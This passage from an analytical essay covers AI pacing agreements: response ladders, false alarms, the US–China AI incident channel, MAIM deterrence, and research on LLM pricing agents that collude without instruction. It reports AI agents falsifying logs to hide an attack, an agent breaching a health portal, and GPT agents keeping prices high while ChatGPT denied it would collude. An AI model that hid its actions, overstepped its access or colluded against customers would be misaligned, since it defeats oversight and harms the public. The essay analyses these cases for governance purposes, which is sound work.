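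The eight-month figure is invented. Recursive self-improvement could make a much smaller lead decisive, so the time allowed for a response should shrink as AI speeds up research.

### A ladder of responses

The parties can save time by agreeing on their responses before anyone cheats. They could start with mild steps and move to harsher ones if the suspected party doesn't cooperate. The deadlines below are only examples.

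| Step | What the other parties do | Deadline | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Ask for an explanation of the evidence | 3 days | It gives a cheat time to hide things |
| Inspection | Examine the site, records and staff concerned | 14 days | The suspect refuses, or fears for its secrets |
| Suspended benefits | Stop supplying chips, shared research or other rewards for taking part | 7 days | The suspect no longer needs them |
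| Matched withdrawal | Do as much forbidden work as the cheat did, and no more | Weeks or months | They misjudge the breach, and the cheat answers their answer |
| Penalties | Take the cheat's deposit, impose sanctions or expel it | Depends on the penalty | A cheat that expects to win doesn't care |

The first three steps take 24 days. If inspectors need three months to detect a breach and the breakout time is four months, that leaves about six days for a stronger response. The other parties would have to prepare a matched withdrawal while the inspection was still under way.

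Matched withdrawal can reduce the gain from cheating without ending the agreement. If Birch trains a model with twice the permitted compute, Alder is allowed to train one of the same size, and both then return to the cap. But training takes time, so Alder may get its model too late. Birch could instead delete its model and accept a longer wait before its next run, though inspectors would need to be confident that it hadn't kept a copy.

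A party that is cheating can also gain time by arguing about procedure. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate itself a violation, and that other parties could presume the refusal hides something worse, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A party that missed the deadline for answering a query would then face an inspection without further debate.

Responding quickly also has risks when a monitoring device can be used to impose penalties, such as switching off chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve such actions, to prevent abuse. Getting approval takes time, so a sensible compromise would be to automate easily reversed steps and require approval for the rest.

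### Accidents and false alarms

Many alarms will be false. Take the three independent checks from the discussion of verification between states, each of which catches half of all breaches and raises a false alarm in 5% of inspections. Suppose the inspected country is cheating during one inspection in 20.

| Evidence needed | Breaches caught | Alarms that are real | Chance that an honest country goes a year of monthly inspections without an alarm |
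|---|---|---|---|
| Any one check | 87.5% | 24% | 16% |
| At least two checks | 50% | 78% | 92% |

A ladder of responses lets the parties act on a single alarm without ending the agreement. One alarm leads to a query, and two lead to an inspection or suspended benefits. If any single alarm ended the agreement, it would probably collapse within a year even if everyone were honest, but if the parties ignored single alarms, they would miss half the breaches.

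A false alarm can restart a race even if nobody formally withdraws. In the two-company assurance game, an unexplained alarm might reduce a company's confidence in its rival from 75% to 60%, below the two-thirds it needs to justify slowing down. The company would then prepare to race, which would look like a breach to its rival.

To distinguish an accident from cheating, investigators can ask whether the party was the first to report the incident, whether it stopped the work at once, and whether it stood to gain. They can also interview staff separately. Falsified records are weaker evidence of human deceit than they used to be, because AI agents can now produce them without instructions. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents behind the attack on Hugging Face falsified logs to conceal their activity.

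Investigators may never be sure about intent, so the remedy shouldn't depend entirely on it. A company that accidentally exceeds a compute cap could delete the model and wait longer before its next run, but keep its deposit. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, which encourages them to report. An AI agreement would also need to limit how many violations a party could claim were accidental.

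### The US–China channel

The United States and China have no pacing agreement to breach, but they are setting up a way to warn each other about AI incidents. They announced it after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, and each government published its own account.

*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes both but replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence (SI)". President Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. A Chinese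 spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, said only that China respects the American wording.

The two names probably matter less than the missing details. Neither passage defines an incident, gives a deadline for reporting one or names an office that would answer. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident. The Chinese list also mentions a planned memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication, but doesn't connect it to AI.

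Earlier attempts to set up an emergency channel between the U.S. and China failed. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that in talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. The two countries did agree later that year to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Officials revived the idea of an emergency channel in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

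The new dialogue between the US and China is part of their trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead it and held a first session during the September trade talks. The link to trade gives the dialogue senior officials who meet regularly, but it also makes it easy for a quarrel about tariffs or chips to interrupt talks about safety.

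Progress since then has been modest. In a November speech, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover responses to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons.

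Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they agreed on "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so this claim needs confirmation from one of the governments. It also reports that the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

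Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Even if both are right, the channel could be worth having, since it would not require either country to slow down.

### What a hotline can do

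During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries opened a direct line the next year. It carried typed text rather than speech, which gave leaders time to translate and think.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. The United States sent aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help it. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the Americans were joining the war.

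An AI hotline could prevent a similar misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in China or the United States. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power network, American engineers could also use the hotline to tell the Chinese which accounts the agents were using and how to shut them out.

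But a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also use the hotline to claim it was an accident. A warning is more believable if it comes with something a liar would be reluctant to offer, such as the agents' full records or a visit by inspectors. The other government might not answer the hotline, either. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

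A hotline could shorten the response to a breach of a pacing agreement by days or perhaps weeks, but it would not shorten the three months inspectors spent looking for the breach.

The two governments also need to agree on when to call. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Experts who spoke to VOA proposed different thresholds for AI. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggested reporting any autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

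An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. A similar breach in China would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold seems better at first, because officials could practise on minor incidents. They could raise it if they received too many reports to read.

### Sharing incidents between companies

A government has to know about an incident before it can warn a rival. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California already has such a law, SB 53, which gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15-day deadline is far too slow for stopping an accident that has crossed a border, though it is acceptable for learning from one.

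Companies can warn each other faster. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If one of them discovers that its agents can escape a common type of test environment, the others can check their own environments before the same thing happens to them.

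Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share signs that Chinese competitors were copying their models. Sharing this information also protects their business. Sharing an embarrassing accident is harder, because rivals could use it to win customers. Removing the company's name from a report would help a little, but there are so few frontier developers that the others could often guess which one it was.

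Sharing information doesn't oblige anybody to stop work, unless the companies have also made if-then commitments to pause.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States that don't trust agreements could instead deter a rival's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that rivals would have good reason to stop a country close to building superintelligence, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the AI and endanger everyone if it didn't. Rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks, then openly attack power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres.

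The best argument for MAIM is that it needs no treaty and no goodwill. A rival that feared for its survival might want to sabotage the project regardless, which makes its threat more believable. Sabotage can also be fast. If detection takes three months and breakout takes four, a committee that needs two months to act is too late, but a cyberattack prepared in advance might not be. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a shared slowdown is worth 8 and racing alone is worth 10. If sabotage would leave the racer with 2, racing alone is worth less on average than the slowdown once the chance of successful sabotage is above 25%.

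Critics doubt that states would know when to strike. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals could miss real progress or mistake harmless work for a dangerous project. Nuclear deterrence deals with an attack that is hard to miss, but AI research can cross an important threshold inside an ordinary data centre. MAIM therefore depends on much the same evidence as a treaty, but has no inspectors to help collect it.

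Sabotage may also only delay a project. A country that loses a data centre may still have its researchers and copies of its models, and it can spread its next project over several hidden or hardened sites. That would make later sabotage harder and a verified agreement harder to reach.

The threat becomes less believable as the required attack becomes more severe. A covert cyberattack might be tolerable, but bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. A leader might reasonably hesitate, and a rival that expected this might keep racing. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines. This is a fair reply to people who demand certainty, but unclear lines also make a mistaken attack more likely.

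With the single-alarm rule in the table above, 76% of alarms were false. Under an agreement, a false alarm means the accused country has to explain itself and perhaps accept an inspection. Under MAIM, it could lead to an attack that destroys one of that country's data centres and provokes retaliation. MAIM seems more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a substitute for an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends that rivals explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centres away from cities and consider AI-assisted inspections. Countries willing to accept those inspections would already have much of what they need for a verified limit.

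## Keeping coordination from becoming collusion

Tools that help AI developers keep an agreement to slow down would also help them collude to raise prices. In the confidential audit described earlier, Alder learns only whether Birch has stayed under a compute cap. The same auditor could tell Alder whether Birch had sold anything below an agreed price, without customers knowing about the check.

### How people could misuse the tools

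Forethought worries about price-fixing and coups. It also fears that selfishness and crime could increase if automated deals replace the social ties that now reward people for treating each other well. It is most worried about confidential tools.

Coup plotters need secrecy, but they have to recruit people who might report them. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.95^20, or 36%. An AI matchmaker that privately found officers who already sympathised might cut each one's chance of reporting to 1%, which would raise the chance that all 20 keep quiet to 82%. Something like an assurance contract could also spare the officers the fear of rebelling alone.

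The public could use the same tools to resist. Forethought notes that small cliques with clear interests often coordinate more easily than other people, so making coordination easier could help large groups catch up. But coordinating a whole society could take a lot of computing power, and Forethought thinks the tools might mostly help the wealthy unless somebody works to spread access.

Forethought therefore supports speeding up "defense-favoured" coordination technologies, which people choose carefully and build with misuse in mind, rather than every kind. It considers the risk low for open group facilitation. It also considers the risk low for charter tech, which predicts how an institution's rules will play out, if everyone can use it. If only a few people had it, they could search a constitution for loopholes that would help them take power. A defense-favoured auditor might answer only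 questions from a public list, so that companies could ask about training runs but not prices.

Forethought's two main reasons for building these tools despite the danger are that the benefits could be very large and that somebody will probably build them anyway with less care. The second reason seems weak for confidential verification, because Forethought doubts the market will pay for it. Donors who fund it can't assume it would have existed without them, so they should settle the safeguards first.

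### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

Companies can keep prices high without making a secret deal, and so can pricing software. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simulated sellers set prices by Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method. The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to cooperation.

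*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used a four-seller version of the same market, and the payoffs show why punishment works. Each seller earns 0.08 a round at competitive prices and 0.20 if all four charge 2.05, the price that maximises their combined profit. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 that round. If the others then return to competitive prices, it earns only 0.08 a round, so after three rounds it has made 0.50 instead of the 0.60 it would have made if all four had stayed at 2.05.

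A pacing agreement could depend on the same pattern, since a matched withdrawal is also a limited punishment followed by a return to cooperation. So it would be hard to build an AI delegate that was good at sustaining a pause but bad at sustaining a cartel.

*Artificial Collusion* objects that Q-learning takes too long to find collusive strategies to matter to a real company. This objection is weaker for language models, because they have already been trained on huge amounts of text.

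In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. The agents could see each other's past prices but couldn't communicate. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In the first, agents were told not to undermine profitability, and they made close to monopoly profits. In the second, agents were reminded that a lower price usually sells more. They charged less, but their prices still averaged 1.69. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and the average price was 1.79.

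The agents seemed to be trying to avoid a price war. Of the 239 sentences in their written plans that mentioned one, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. When Fish and colleagues rewound a market and inserted a plan to avoid a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that trying to avoid a price war helped cause the high prices.

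Agents can also collude by avoiding competition with each other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models running firms with several products divided the market between them, again without being told to.

Later experiments tried to break the pattern. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number and type of agents. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) and *Institutional AI* (2026) tested warnings and penalties.

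| Change to the market | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One agent is patient and the other short-sighted | Prices were 10% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for two patient agents | Keppo and colleagues |
| One agent sees less market data | 7% above | Keppo and colleagues |
| More than two patient agents | 36% above with three, 11% with four and 3% with five | Keppo and colleagues |
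| A larger model competes with a smaller one | 21% above, so almost no improvement | Keppo and colleagues |
| The instructions warn against collusion | Prices fell but often stayed above the competitive level | Garra |
| Agents expect to pay damages for high prices | Prices came close to the competitive level | Garra |
| An active newcomer enters the market | Prices fell below the competitive benchmark | Garra |
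| An outside institution enforces public rules with fines | The median severity of collusion fell from 3.5 to 2.0; a written prohibition alone left it at 3.0 | *Institutional AI* |

Using AI agents from different companies doesn't reliably reduce collusion. In Lee's experiment, four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought, four Gemini sellers 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above what even a monopoly would charge. Mixing the models didn't reduce collusion by itself, though a market with one seller running each model was less collusive than the average single-model market.

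### What this means for AI delegates

These markets are simple, and nobody has tested whether delegates negotiating an AI slowdown would start fixing prices as well. The results also conflict on how much having more sellers protects against collusion. Keppo and colleagues found only modest price increases with four sellers, while Lee, using different models and a different measure, found strong collusion with four Claude or Gemini sellers.

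Lee does cite some evidence from real markets. A study of German petrol stations found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Delegates negotiating a pause could also talk to each other, which the pricing agents couldn't do.

Alder therefore shouldn't rely on telling its delegate not to collude, or on asking whether it would. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would collude, it answered no, although agents running on the same family of models had kept prices high. Someone outside the companies should compare prices and release dates before and after the delegates start meeting. Alder should also be careful about tuning its delegate for profit. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that automatically optimizing agents' instructions made their collusion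 more stable, and that these agents also colluded in new markets.

A simple precaution would be to give the pacing delegate no information about prices or customers and no authority over them. The delegate could then miss useful trades, such as accepting a longer delay in return for a share of revenue, but those are the trades most likely to hurt customers.

### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

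Amodei and his supporters may sincerely fear AI and still be building a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would let the leading companies spend less on training without worrying that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year before training costs and spends $25 billion on training, and therefore loses $5 billion. If it and all its rivals agree to halve their training budgets, it makes a profit of $7.5 billion without raising prices.

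The magazine also argues that inspections would help such a cartel. It compares them to the publication of railway rates, which railway companies lobbied for in order to expose cartel members that secretly gave customers rebates. In AI, inspections would expose a "cheat" that gave customers a better model sooner. Like The Blaze, the magazine expects new rules to burden start-ups. It also argues that an agreement with China could remove competition from cheap open models such as Kimi K3, GLM and DeepSeek.

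This is a good account of how pacing could go wrong, and it shows that a company's support for pacing is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. But any workable agreement has to leave its members better off than racing, or they won't sign. The railway comparison also leaves out people who aren't customers. Secret rebates didn't endanger them, but a rushed model might break into a hospital's network.

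Whether pacing protects incumbents depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the largest training run by Alder, an incumbent, used 10^27 FLOP, and the largest by Elm, a newcomer, used 10^26. If both triple their runs every year, Elm stays ten times behind, and a six-week pause for everyone doesn't change that. But a cap at 10^27 stops Alder's runs from growing while Elm's continue to grow, so Elm catches up in just over two years. A rule that made every developer spend $100 million on compliance would favor Alder, because Alder could easily afford it and the expense might put Elm out of business.

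### Who gets to set the pace

Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, even if its leaders mean well. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic abandoned its pause pledge, which gives his argument some support.

Amodei's defenders can reply that he asked for regulation of every American frontier developer in the same September essay, and that companies already set the pace by racing, which nobody voted for either. Both replies are fair, but a private agreement would still lack democratic approval. While the government refuses to act, a temporary agreement among companies might be better than a race, provided that public rules replace it as soon as they exist.

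People outside the agreement have different complaints. A cap that China helped write, set at the same level for both countries, would address the Chinese complaint that Amodei's plan widens America's lead. But it would let China catch up, which Amodei wants to prevent, so his plan doesn't include such a cap.

Developers of open models can't comply with rules that require them to control a model after release. But open models can also help defenders. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face used GLM to analyse the July attack because Claude's restrictions on cybersecurity requests got in the way. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, which justifies limits on publishing the most capable new models, but not weaker ones. Companies that keep their models closed should also give defenders like Hugging Face quick access to unrestricted versions, even though a few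 might misuse them.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The developers should publish the agreement, the questions that auditors may ask and whether each member has complied, because outsiders can't object to a deal they don't know about. But publishing too much could help a cartel, as the railway example suggests, so they should keep future launch dates and details of unreleased models private. The public would then have to trust an inspector on those points.

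Any developer that accepts the same checks should be able to join, and someone other than the existing members should decide on applications. But each new member could cheat or leak secrets. Inspections are also expensive for a small company, so members could pay for them in proportion to their compute.

An expiry date stops an emergency measure from becoming permanent, but it also weakens the agreement as the date approaches. If a pause expires on 31 December, a developer that cheats in December loses little when the others stop cooperating, and rivals who expect this may start preparing in November. Members could reduce the problem by deciding on renewal six months before the expiry date and leaving their deposits in place for some time after it.

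A cap that binds the leaders hardest helps newcomers, but the leaders have the most to lose by signing. Such a cap also brings more companies close to the frontier. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller lead makes a race more dangerous, so removing the cap all at once could leave the world worse off than before it was imposed. Raising it in small steps would be safer.

Public oversight means that an agency can see the confidential records and end the agreement. In *Institutional AI*, the outside institution issued 427 fines in 90 runs, so the agency would also need the power to punish. But oversight is slow, and officials could leak secrets or use their access to help their own government seize power. Splitting the job between an agency, the courts and a legislature would make such misuse harder, but it would also make oversight slower.

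Finally, consumer groups, small companies and poorer countries should have negotiation and auditing tools as good as those of the leading developers. Somebody would have to pay for this, and wider access would also help criminals get the tools. Forethought describes the same difficulty for tools that match people with shared interests, where exposing users' data invites surveillance but hiding it completely lets criminals conspire. It makes sense to spread open tools first and restrict confidential ones to approved purposes.

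### A test for a proposed agreement

A good first question is whether the members would still profit from the agreement if AI turned out to be harmless. If they would, they may have reasons unrelated to safety for keeping it. The other questions are who monitors the agreement and who is excluded from it.

Suppose Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood are considering two agreements, and describe both as safety measures.

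| Question | Testing Pact | Stability Pact |
|---|---|---|
| What does it limit? | Training above 10^27 FLOP, until a developer's latest model passes a published test for sabotage | Each member to one new model a year, on dates the members share with each other |
| Would members still profit if AI were harmless? | Very little, because their models would pass and training would resume | Yes, because they would spend less on training every year |
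| Who can see the terms and results? | Everyone | Only the members |
| What happens to a newcomer? | It can grow up to the cap without joining, or join on the same terms | It needs two members' approval to join and get access to their shared safety tests |
| What do the leaders give up? | Their next large training run, and any savings go to published safety research | Little, because they keep their places |
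| When does it end? | After 12 months, unless a public agency renews it | When all the members agree |
| Who can stop it? | The agency or a court | A court, if it finds out |

The Testing Pact passes. Customers might still wait longer for better models, and the companies would need legal protection before signing. They would also need an independent evaluator to run the test, since a leader could fail it on purpose to keep the limit in place longer. But if the danger turns out to be small, the limit ends soon, and Elm can keep growing in the meantime.

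The Stability Pact fails every criterion. Publishing it, adding an end date and admitting Elm would improve it, but not enough, because it would still reward its members for releasing fewer models, however safe those models were. To pass, it would have to replace the annual quota with a limit that ends once the models are shown to be safe.
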